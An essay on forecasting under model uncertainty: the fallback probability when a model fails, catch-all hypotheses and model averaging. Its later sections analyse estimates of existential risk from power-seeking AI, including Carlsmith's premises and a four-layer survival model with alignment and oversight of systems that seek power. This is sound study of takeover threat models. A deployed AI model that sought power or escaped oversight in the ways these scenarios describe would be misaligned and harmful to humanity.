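Some confident estimates by engineers and officials have failed badly. Plous cites NASA's estimate, before the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, that one launch in 100,000 would end in disaster. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th mission. If the estimate had been correct, the chance of losing a shuttle that early would have been about 1 in 4,000. Alexander's essay mentions investment bankers who gave their trading strategy a 1-in-10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year, shortly before the financial crisis of 2007. People remember these cases because the estimates failed, and nobody keeps a list of the one-in-100,000 estimates that held up, so the cases don't show how often such estimates fail.

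Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, avoided that problem by collecting judgements before the people making them knew the answers. He analysed more than 60,000 assessments by some 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to judging false statements true, despite strong professional incentives to be accurate. He thought this overconfidence was treatable. Plous's survey of the research also suggests this, since weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who all get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence.

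Forecasting tournaments also give regular feedback, but they are a poor test of the most extreme probabilities. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes a contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. The winning team's best algorithm was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That figure combines forecasts of 55% with forecasts of 99%, so it doesn't show how often the near-certain ones were wrong.

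The contest used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.99% lowers the score by only 0.0001 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.02 if it doesn't. Both changes are too small to have much effect on who wins. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty for a failed forecast would be twice as large at 99.99% as at 99%.

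The number of questions needed is a bigger obstacle. If a forecaster makes *n* independent predictions and all of them come true, their failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 200 correct predictions in a row, it could still be 1.5%. A forecaster would need about 3,000 correct predictions in a row to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, and about three million to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

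## What to expect if the model fails

The analyst's 84% for the bill rested partly on a guess that it had a 30% chance of passing if her vote count was unsound. That 30% is P(X|¬A), or "the fallback" for short. Ord and colleagues thought it was generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. A forecaster can check a model for weak points, but can't use the model to work out what happens once it has failed.

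Her answer depends on the fallback as follows:

| Fallback | Considered probability | Chance the bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| 30% | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Raising the fallback by ten points raises the answer by two, because her residual probability is 20%. The range from 79% to 96% matters to the charity director, who must lay off staff if the bill fails and would put the risk of layoffs at about 1 in 5 with the lowest fallback and 1 in 28 with the highest.

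### Choosing the fallback

One option is a base rate. If 40% of bills at this stage pass by the end of the year, a fallback of 40% gives 86%. Anyone can check that figure, but it covers all bills at this stage, and the analyst needs the passage rate among bills for which someone's confident count turned out to be unsound. Suppose her records show ten such bills, three of which passed. That supports 30%, but with only ten cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

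She could also return to what she believed before she started counting. If that was 60%, the answer is 90%. This makes sense when the failure has nothing to do with the bill, as with a broken spreadsheet, because she only loses the evidence she thought she had. It works badly when the failure is evidence about the bill. If the count is unreliable because several members lied about their intentions, the bill is probably less likely to pass than she first thought.

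An even split between passing and failing gives a fallback of 50% and an answer of 88%. The main advantage of an even split is that it requires no information.

The method that takes the most work is to list the ways the count could fail and estimate each one separately. If a case involves more than one failure, the analyst assigns it to whichever happens first, so that no case is counted twice.

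| What goes wrong | Chance of this | Chance the bill still passes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leadership never schedules a vote | 6% | 0% | 0.0% |
| A scandal splits the coalition | 4% | 25% | 1.0% |
| She misread some members' promises | 6% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Something she has not thought of | 4% | 35% | 1.4% |
| All failures | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |

The 30% in the last row is an average of very different situations. A colleague who knows the leadership can now dispute the 6% alone. The row for things she has not thought of still needs a guess, but it covers only 4% of the probability, so even a very wrong guess changes the answer by less than three points. For a one-off political question, this is usually the best of the four methods, unless there is a good record of what happened after similar models failed. An even split makes sense only when nothing better is available.

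### Does doubt pull a forecast towards 50%?

The formula makes the considered probability a weighted average of the model output and the fallback, so doubting the model moves the forecast towards the fallback, not necessarily towards 50% as people often assume. When the model output is near 0% or 100%, the move is nearly always towards 50%, but in the middle of the scale it may not be. For example, if a model gives 40% and the fallback is 5%, a 20% chance of model failure lowers the forecast to 33%.

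Alexander's claim that someone who knows nothing starts at 50% suits an election with two evenly matched candidates, but not the main example in *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, which is whether two satellites will collide. Suppose they collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate of the gap is 30 metres. In a simple one-dimensional model with normally distributed errors, the chance of a collision is about 0.003% if the estimate has a standard error of 5 metres, 16% if it is 30 metres, and 0.8% if it is 1,000 metres. As the standard error grows, the probability rises and then falls, because two satellites in unknown positions will almost certainly miss.

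The post describes this fall in the estimated collision probability as troubling, since adding noise to the measurements does not make a satellite safer. Commenters answered that a low probability is correct for someone with no tracking data, just as someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can safely predict losing. One commenter imagined a control room where the tracking data imply a 70% chance of safety, but a colleague says 99.9% because satellites hardly ever collide. The colleague has the base rate right but ignores the tracking data.

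The author also warned against treating ignorance as evidence. An event that a forecaster knows little about could have a true frequency of 1 in 10,000. If the forecaster gives it 10% because going lower would seem overconfident, and then multiplies that 10% into a longer calculation, the result will be wrong by the same factor.

Log-odds give a more mathematical argument for the pull towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and finds evidence that doubles the odds (one bit), which takes her to 67%. She then decides the evidence is equally likely to be worth zero bits or two. The average is still one bit, but her probability is now the average of 50% and 80%, or 65%. If she had started at 20%, one bit would have taken her to 33%, and the same uncertainty would have taken her to 35%. In both cases the doubt moves her towards 50%. This always happens when the doubt is symmetric in log-odds,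 because a bit away from 50% changes the probability less than a bit towards it.

Lopsided doubt can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the total evidence amounts to three bits in favour of an event and a 10% chance that it amounts to 17 bits against. The average is again one bit, which corresponds to 67%, but the forecaster's probability is about 80%.

The argument also assumes that doubt leaves the average strength of the evidence unchanged, which is usually false when a model may be broken. A forecaster who learns that her evidence may be worthless should treat it as weaker on average, so her probability should move back towards where it started. If it started at one in a million and the evidence raised it to one in a thousand, an even chance that the evidence is worthless lowers it to about one in 2,000.

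Another problem with an even split is that it depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. The bill gets 50% if the outcomes are passing and not passing, but 33% if they are passing, losing the vote and never reaching a vote. If she also separates passing with amendments from passing without them, the bill is back to 50%. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson gives the example of someone who receives a wrapped book and thinks it is either a novel or a collection of poems. An even split makes a novel 50% likely. If it then occurs to the person that poems can be in verse or in prose, an even split over the three possibilities lowers the novel to 33%, although the person has learned nothing about the book.

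For the bill, choosing 33% instead of 50% changes the answer by only about three points. The choice matters far more for very small risks. In the one-in-a-billion example, choosing 50% would have raised the reader's estimate from about one in a million to one in 2,000.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science faced the same problem when they asked how a scientist should leave room for theories nobody has thought of yet. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories under discussion is true. Without it, the probabilities of the known theories must add up to 1, so a new theory starts at zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

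To use Bayes' rule, a scientist needs two numbers for each hypothesis: a prior, which is its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If τ is the prior of the catch-all and x is its likelihood, the total probability of the evidence E is

P(E) = P(H₁) P(E|H₁) + P(H₂) P(E|H₂) + … + τx

A scientist can work out P(E|H₁) from what the theory H₁ predicts. The catch-all predicts nothing in particular, so x, the probability of E given the catch-all, has no definite value. P(E) depends on x and is the denominator of every updated probability, so the missing value affects all of them.

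*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and 20% if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a dirty one, so if she began with equal priors, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is dirty. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen after the five positives.

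Suppose that she had set aside 1% for a catch-all at the start, and split the rest evenly between clean and dirty. After the five positives, the catch-all's probability depends almost entirely on x:

| Likelihood of five positives under the catch-all | Updated probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 32 (each test is like a coin toss) | 66% |
| 1 | 98% |

Leaving out unlikely alternatives doesn't solve the problem. A scientist can estimate the prior probability that a theory is false by adding up the priors of its most plausible rivals. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examined the idea that if this estimate is good, the same short list can be used to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the theory were false. The inspector's case shows how this can fail. If contaminated strips have a prior of only 0.1%, dropping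 them hardly changes the prior probability that the kitchen is not clean. But including them raises the probability of five positives, given that the kitchen is not clean, about sevenfold, and makes contaminated strips the best explanation, at 86%.

Statisticians had argued about the same leftover probability. In an exchange that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces, Dennis Lindley proposed giving unknown hypotheses a probability of ε and treating all his other probabilities as conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and joked that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny. He also objected that the probabilities would no longer be properly normalised, because their total would depend on ε.

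Shimony advised giving the catch-all no number. Scientists would compare the theories they take seriously and make no claim about how likely one of them is to be true. In 1992, John Earman described how a new theory could get its prior by being "shaved off" the catch-all, while the old theories kept theirs. He was not satisfied with this, because the catch-all shrinks each time. If it starts at 20% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the new theories get 10%, 5% and 2.5%, and later ones have little chance of catching up. He also thought that shaving off described scientific revolutions poorly, because a revolution can change how people see all the existing theories.

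Wenmackers and Romeijn tried to avoid the shrinking by leaving τ without a value. In the vocal version of their method, τ and x stay in the equations as symbols and cancel when a scientist divides the probability of one known theory by that of another. The inspector can therefore still work out that a dirty kitchen is about three million times as likely as a clean one. The silent version leaves out the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on one of the known theories being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version during ordinary work and switching to the vocal version when somebody proposes a new theory. The scientist then gives the new theory a prior as if it had been there from the start, rescales the others in proportion and applies the old evidence to all of them.

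This works for comparing theories, but a forecaster usually needs more. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives only conditional beliefs. The charity director cannot plan for layoffs using a probability that holds only if the analyst's list of possibilities is complete.

De Canson argues that the catch-all can have an ordinary probability, because someone can have evidence about a hypothesis without knowing what it contains. If the person with the wrapped book knows that the giver loves experimental literature, they have good reason to think the book is something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists have later abandoned has evidence that the current ones will be abandoned too. De Canson adds that familiar hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, for instance when someone knows exactly what a novel is but doesn't know the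 giver's tastes.

De Canson is right that a track record can give the catch-all a prior, but it helps less with the likelihood. A history of abandoned theories suggests how often current theories fail, but not how probable a given experimental result is if they have failed. A forecaster has the same difficulty, because past model failures are evidence about P(¬A) but inform the fallback only if someone recorded what happened next.

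Naming specific failures reduces the problem, because a forecaster can estimate how likely the evidence would be under each one. Suppose it is mid-December and the leadership has still not scheduled a vote on the bill. The analyst thinks there was a 10% chance of this if her count is sound, 90% if the leadership never intends to hold a vote, 50% after a scandal and 10% if she merely misread some promises. She has no idea how likely it was under a failure she has not thought of. If the chances of passing in each case stay the same, her probability for the bill falls from 84% to between 50% and 54%, whatever value she gives the unknown likelihood. If she had lumped all the failures together under one unknown likelihood, her probability could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

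### Planning for the model to be wrong

Someone with a pessimistic model has to decide how much effort to devote to the possibility that it is wrong. Suppose the model gives a project a one-in-1,000 chance of success, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong and the chance of success is actually 50%. Extra work would double the odds either way. If the model is right, the work adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, and if the model is wrong, it adds about 17. When these gains are weighted by 95% and 5%, roughly nine-tenths of the expected benefit comes from the case in which the model is wrong.

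In his April 2022 post "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky warned against picking a way for the model to be wrong and acting as if it were true. He thought humanity was almost certain to lose control of advanced AI and die, and he had noticed people defending unpromising schemes on the grounds that everyone was doomed anyway if the schemes failed. He objected that they would not stop at one convenient assumption. A plan that relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, applies in only one case out of 1,000. He also thought that when a model of a hard problem is wrong, the problem turns out to be harder than expected more often than easier, and that desperate schemes usually do harm.

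The bill's opponents face a small version of this choice. They can't stop the bill if the analyst's count is sound, so they care about the 20% of cases in which it is not. They could spend their money on advertisements aimed at one senator who they hope is secretly wavering. If there is a 1% chance that they are right about the senator, and the advertisements would then raise the chance of defeat by 40 points, the expected gain is 0.4 points. Or they could keep in touch with every undecided member and with the office that schedules votes. If that raises the chance of defeat by five points whenever the count is unsound, the expected gain is one point. The advertisements might also annoy other members, and if that lowers the chance of defeat by three points in the other 19% of cases where the count is unsound, the advertisements would do more harm than good.

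Yudkowsky preferred this kind of general readiness. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* quotes him giving the same advice in November 2021. He saw no way out through hard work alone, but he said people could hope for a miracle that proved some part of his model wrong, and could prepare for it by doing sensible work in the world as it appeared to be. Something like this may have happened to his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After the release of ChatGPT, policymakers began to discuss extinction from AI much more seriously, and MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act. In 2023 it changed its strategy and took up policy work.

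He proposed measuring "dignity" by humanity's log-odds of survival, so that a project earns one point for doubling the odds. At odds of 1 to 1,000, one doubling adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival, which can make any single project look pointless. But ten projects that each double the odds would together bring them to about even. Log-odds are useful for crediting each contribution when success needs many, but a person choosing between two complete plans should still compare the chances of survival.

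Jeffrey Ladish agreed with most of this but disliked the name. "Dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death, and he worried that it would discourage people from looking for good plans. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he suggested a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind looks for "outs", cards that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will turn up. Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. He told people not to bet on one clever scheme, and to spend most of their time searching for outs if they had none.

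Commenters objected to the analogy because a Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who plays to the outs they can see may ruin others they have not noticed. One commenter added that an out can be the next few turns going less badly than expected, in which case ordinary sound play is better than a gamble. Another worried that a hundred people playing to different outs would work against one another. These objections apply most strongly to plans that could do damage if their assumptions are false, such as drastic attempts to buy time.

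Ladish replied that he did not know of any outs, but was working on things that an out might require. He said this was different from assuming a comfortable improbability. If success requires four independent parts, each with a 20% chance of being ready in time, the chance of success is 0.16%. Raising one part's chance to 40% doubles the chance of success to 0.32%, and someone can work on that part without believing that the other three will be ready.

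## Averaging over several models and uncertain inputs

Ord's formula averages over two cases, one in which the argument is sound and one in which it is not. Forecasters often have several complete models of the same question, and they can average over those in the same way. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. If M₁ and M₂ are the models and D is the data so far, the averaged forecast is

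P(X|D) = P(X|M₁) P(M₁|D) + P(X|M₂) P(M₂|D)

with another term for each extra model. P(M₁|D) is the weight on the first model, meaning the probability that it is the true one given the data. (This version assumes that the data affect the forecast only by showing which model is true.) To update the weights, the forecaster multiplies each one by the probability its model gave to what actually happened, then rescales them so that they add up to 1.

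Suppose the analyst has a second model of the bill, which uses only the government's poll ratings and the time left in the session. It gives the bill a 60% chance of passing. She trusts the two models equally, so she averages their forecasts and gets 79%. She then tries both models on a bill that failed last session.

| Model | Forecast for this bill | Old weight | Probability it gave to the earlier failure | New weight |
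|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 98% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Poll ratings | 60% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

Her new average is 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.676, or about 68%. It fell by 11 points, although both models' forecasts for the current bill stayed the same.

### When none of the models is true

One old bill moved the weights that far because the rule assumes that one of the models is exactly right. The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called this the closed case in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994). In the open case, no model on the list is true and nobody can write down the one that is. Most forecasts about politics and technology belong to the open case.

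Suppose one model gives every bill at this stage a 60% chance of passing and another gives every bill 90%, while the true rate is 70%. If 35 of the first 50 bills pass, that result is about 740 times as likely under the 60% model as under the 90% model. A forecaster who started with equal weights now gives the 60% model 99.9% of the weight and forecasts about 60%. More data will only make the forecaster more confident in that model, although a fixed mixture with two-thirds of the weight on the 60% model and one-third on the other would have forecast exactly 70%.

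In the open case, then, a weight of 99.9% means that the model has done much better than the others on the list, not that it is 99.9% likely to be true. Adding a catch-all hypothesis brings back the problem of its missing likelihood. Statisticians also use stacking, which picks the mixture of models that would have predicted past outcomes best. It would find the two-to-one mixture here, but it needs a record of similar cases.

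A forecaster without such a record has to choose the weights by judgement, and can easily count the same idea twice. If the analyst built three slightly different vote counts and gave each the same weight as the poll model, the counts would get three-quarters of the total weight without any new evidence in their favour.

### Why a bet follows the arithmetic mean

Once the forecaster has weights, the fair price for a bet on a single event is the weighted arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world is one with no risk of catastrophe, and a 99% chance that it is one where catastrophe is certain. A ticket that pays $1 in a catastrophe is worth nothing in the safe world and $1 in the other, so its fair price is 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1 = 99 cents. (This ignores the trouble of collecting the winnings.)

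The geometric mean raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Here it is 0^0.01 × 1^0.99 = 0, so a 1% belief that the world is safe cancels a 99% belief that it is doomed. Someone who used this mean as a betting price would give the ticket away and lose 99 cents on average.

The geometric mean also fails in less extreme cases. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean gives 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, which don't add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives the correct 50%, but this method still misprices other bets. Suppose a bet wins $80 or loses $20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. At the arithmetic mean of 25%, the bet earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a chance of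 about 9%, at which the bet would lose $11 on average. Geometric averages are easier to justify when a forecaster is pooling different people's opinions, which is a separate problem.

The typical model can mislead in the same way. If nine out of ten equally trusted models give an event a 1% chance and the tenth gives it 91%, the median is 1%, but the average is 10%, so the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens is 10 cents.

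The spread between models still shows how far a forecast could move if someone found out which model was right, and it affects bets on repeated events. With the coin above, the chance of heads twice in a row is 49%, compared with 25% for a fair coin, because both tosses depend on which coin it is.

### Carlsmith's six stages

The gap between the mean and the typical case tends to widen when a forecaster multiplies several uncertain numbers. The best-known example about AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

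| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make strategic plans and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
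| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The product can double without any of the six changing dramatically; for example, raising the two 40% figures to 57% would double it.

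A reader who now considers the first premise settled could set its probability to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. But the later probabilities may need to change too. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to make them safe, and something will have more years to go wrong before then.

Few people have put numbers on catastrophic AI risk in this way. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on this risk typically describes uncertainty with narratives or sets of scenarios rather than explicit probabilities, so the work is hard to use for setting priorities or risk thresholds.

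### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for essays that could change its views on AI. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its direction. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), estimated a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that humans could not control.

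Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums and a blog where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked them for a probability for each stage of a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. A computer then picked one person's answer for the first stage, another person's for the second and so on, multiplied them, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected other civilisations when the galaxy seems as if it should be full of them.

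About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty was 50% or higher. The 1.6% figure was the geometric mean of the products' odds, converted back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the products was about 9.6%.

A low answer at any stage pulls the product down, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, six stages at 60% each give a product of 4.7%. If each stage is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, each still averages 60%, but the median product falls to 2.0%. The mean product stays at 4.7% because a few high products balance the many low ones.

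*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, shows why the mean does not move. For any two uncertain numbers x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the average and cov, the covariance, measures whether the two tend to be high together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the average of the product is the product of the averages. In the interactive model, adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's inputs cut the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed.

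Restating the argument in terms of survival reverses the effect. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves six problems, each with a 60% chance. The probability of survival is then 4.7%, and adding the same uncertainty as before lowers the median to 2.0%. The typical simulation now looks more dangerous, although the only change is that the forecaster is less certain about the inputs. The mean is the same with or without the uncertainty, so a bettor who uses the mean would not be misled by either version.

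The Fermi paradox concerns the probability that there are no other civilisations. Scott Alexander gave the example of God flipping a coin and making 10 billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that humanity is alone. More uncertainty about the number of civilisations can therefore raise the probability that there are no others. The chance of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is itself an average over the possible levels of risk.

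One reader of the essay raised this objection in the comments, noting that the contest had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds. By that standard the survey's answer was about 9.6%, close to the roughly 9% that the fund's own figures implied for loss of control by 2100. Bates replied that the contest allowed other conceptions of probability, and that any single average hides the spread, which was the essay's main point. The spread matters for some decisions, but it does not affect the price of a single bet.

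Bates also advised funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, especially by studying whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. This advice is useful if research can settle the question. But each of the 5,000 products combines the opinions of different people, so the spread shows how much the respondents disagreed, not how risk varies across 5,000 possible worlds. The same reader noted that a 10% risk can be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%, depending on which facts the forecaster treats as fixed. A funder therefore learns little from a wide spread until someone identifies the facts behind it and whether anyone can discover or change them.

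Mixing people's answers causes another problem, which also affects the arithmetic mean. Suppose an optimist gives all six stages 10% and a pessimist gives them all 99%. Their products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer picks each stage's answer from one or the other at random, the average product is only 2.6%, because it rarely takes all six from the pessimist. This method assumes that their disagreements about the six stages are unrelated, but those disagreements probably come from different views of how hard AI is to control.

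The survey shows signs of correlation between answers. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the average was about 17%, nearly twice the average when he mixed answers from different respondents. Missing answers may explain part of that gap. Bates accepted that correlation was the strongest argument against the method, but found that most of the correlated answers concerned a single stage and thought the low-risk worlds would remain after correcting for it. The 17% is the better summary of what these respondents believed, though they were a small group who had chosen to read about AI risk.

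### The multiple stage fallacy

Splitting an event into stages can make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI safety, gives the example of Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to less than 2%. The article accepts that a low forecast might have been reasonable at the time. The likely mistake was to think that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would still have only a 50% chance at each of the last two.

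Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage would be 50%, the same as Silver's estimate. But weak candidates rarely pass four stages, so if Trump passed four, there would be a 69% chance that he was strong and a 68% chance that he would pass both remaining stages. Silver's figures imply a 25% chance of passing both. At the outset, Trump's chance of winning the nomination would be 8%, about five times the product of six 50% chances.

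Two other mistakes also lower the estimate. Many people are reluctant to give any stage a probability above, say, 80%. Ten stages at 80% multiply to 11%, whereas ten at 95% multiply to 60%. Forecasters also list stages as necessary when the event could happen without them. Carlsmith's total, for example, covers one kind of catastrophe, and he said there were others.

Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem, so the product is correct if every probability is conditional on the earlier stages and every stage is necessary. Carlsmith stated his premises conditionally and added an appendix on the hazards of multi-step arguments, so Silver's mistake is not built into his report. Critics who point to the number of stages still have to show which of his conditional probabilities is too low, or how the catastrophe he describes could happen without one of the premises.

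Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected to the structure itself. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, he argues that many groups are trying to build AGI and any of them could cause a catastrophe, so survival is the outcome that requires a long list of things to go right. Someone would have to build a safe system and then quickly use it to end the danger from the others. The opposing view is that people have usually got through new dangers without meeting such a list of conditions.

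A forecaster can estimate the risk of catastrophe by listing the steps that lead to it or the steps that lead to survival. Both methods would give the same answer if the forecaster made no mistakes, but they lead to different errors because each list tends to omit other routes to its outcome. Estimating the risk both ways takes little effort and helps reveal these errors. A forecaster who gets 5% from one list and 60% from the other has left something out or misjudged a step, and can look for the mistake.

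### Four layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), organised their estimate around how humanity might survive. They borrowed the "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention, in which a disaster happens only if it gets through a hole in every layer of protection. They described four layers:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
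- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of doing so.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so its probability of destruction is

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

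where the letters stand for the layers in order. "Destroyed" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. Someone who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets 66%, and someone who gives each 90% gets one in 10,000.

Cappelen and colleagues argued that putting the risk below 5% requires a lot of optimism. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. Alignment or oversight would then have to work at least 75% of the time to hold the risk to 5%.

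They also claimed that the difficulties facing each layer are structurally independent, though they acknowledged some overlap between alignment and oversight. Correlation between the layers' failures can greatly change the total. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe. Each layer fails more often in the hard case, but its chance of failing always averages 50% across the two cases.

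| Each layer's chance of failing, if AI is hard to make safe | Each layer's chance of failing, if it is easy | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 40% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 20.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 40.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The formula remains correct in every row because it uses conditional probabilities. In the row with 80% and 20%, the four layers fail with probabilities of 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. The probabilities rise because each failure is evidence that AI is hard to make safe. A forecaster who enters 50% four times has not updated on the earlier failures. Correlation can also lower the chance that all four layers fail. That chance could be below 6.25% if the conditions that make a ban fail are the same ones that make alignment easy.

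*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that oversight depends on alignment, because people will probably need AI to monitor very powerful AI, and they cannot trust the monitoring AI if alignment has failed. Grossi assumes that half of the 50% chance of successful oversight comes from methods that need aligned AI. Without those methods, oversight has a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure, so the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%. Some oversight would also amount to a ban on research, which would not help once the ban has failed. If the 50% is divided equally among methods that need aligned AI, methods that amount to a ban, and other methods, removing the first two raises the overall probability to 10.4%.

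Grossi recognised that his adjustment corrects one input and leaves the formula unchanged. Its size depends on the equal split between methods, which has the same weakness as any other even split between possibilities. Even if oversight never worked, the total would be only 12.5%. A common cause that weakened all four layers could matter much more.

He also pointed out that trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another. If governments cut funding for AI research after a serious accident and someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date. Cappelen and colleagues described the reverse conflict, in which a safety tool that stops an AI system from destroying a small city might also prevent the public alarm that would have led to a ban. One table of fixed probabilities can't represent such effects, so someone comparing policies would need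 a separate set of numbers for each policy.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that there may be other ways to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems in which the aligned ones restrain the rest. Adding layers can only lower the product, so the four-layer figure is an upper bound. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away. The friend could stay away for a reason not on the list, but that would be surprising.

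However, people have often seen friends miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Grossi showed that adding one unlisted layer with a 50% chance of working cuts the estimated risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to 0.4%. Dung suggested pairing the four-layer estimate, as an upper bound, with a lower bound from a direct argument for catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's. A direct argument gives a lower bound because it leaves out other routes to disaster. The true risk lies between the two only if the probabilities in each argument are right and both arguments use the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. But Carlsmith's estimate only covers the period to 2070, while the four-layer estimate covers thousands of years.

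## Doubt about one's own judgement and weight for other people's

The analyst lowered her forecast for the bill from 98% to 84% because she gave her vote count only an 80% chance of being sound. That 80% is also her own judgement and may be wrong. If she makes an allowance for that, she can doubt the allowance too, and so on without end. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that anyone who followed this reasoning consistently would end up believing nothing.

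### Hume's regress

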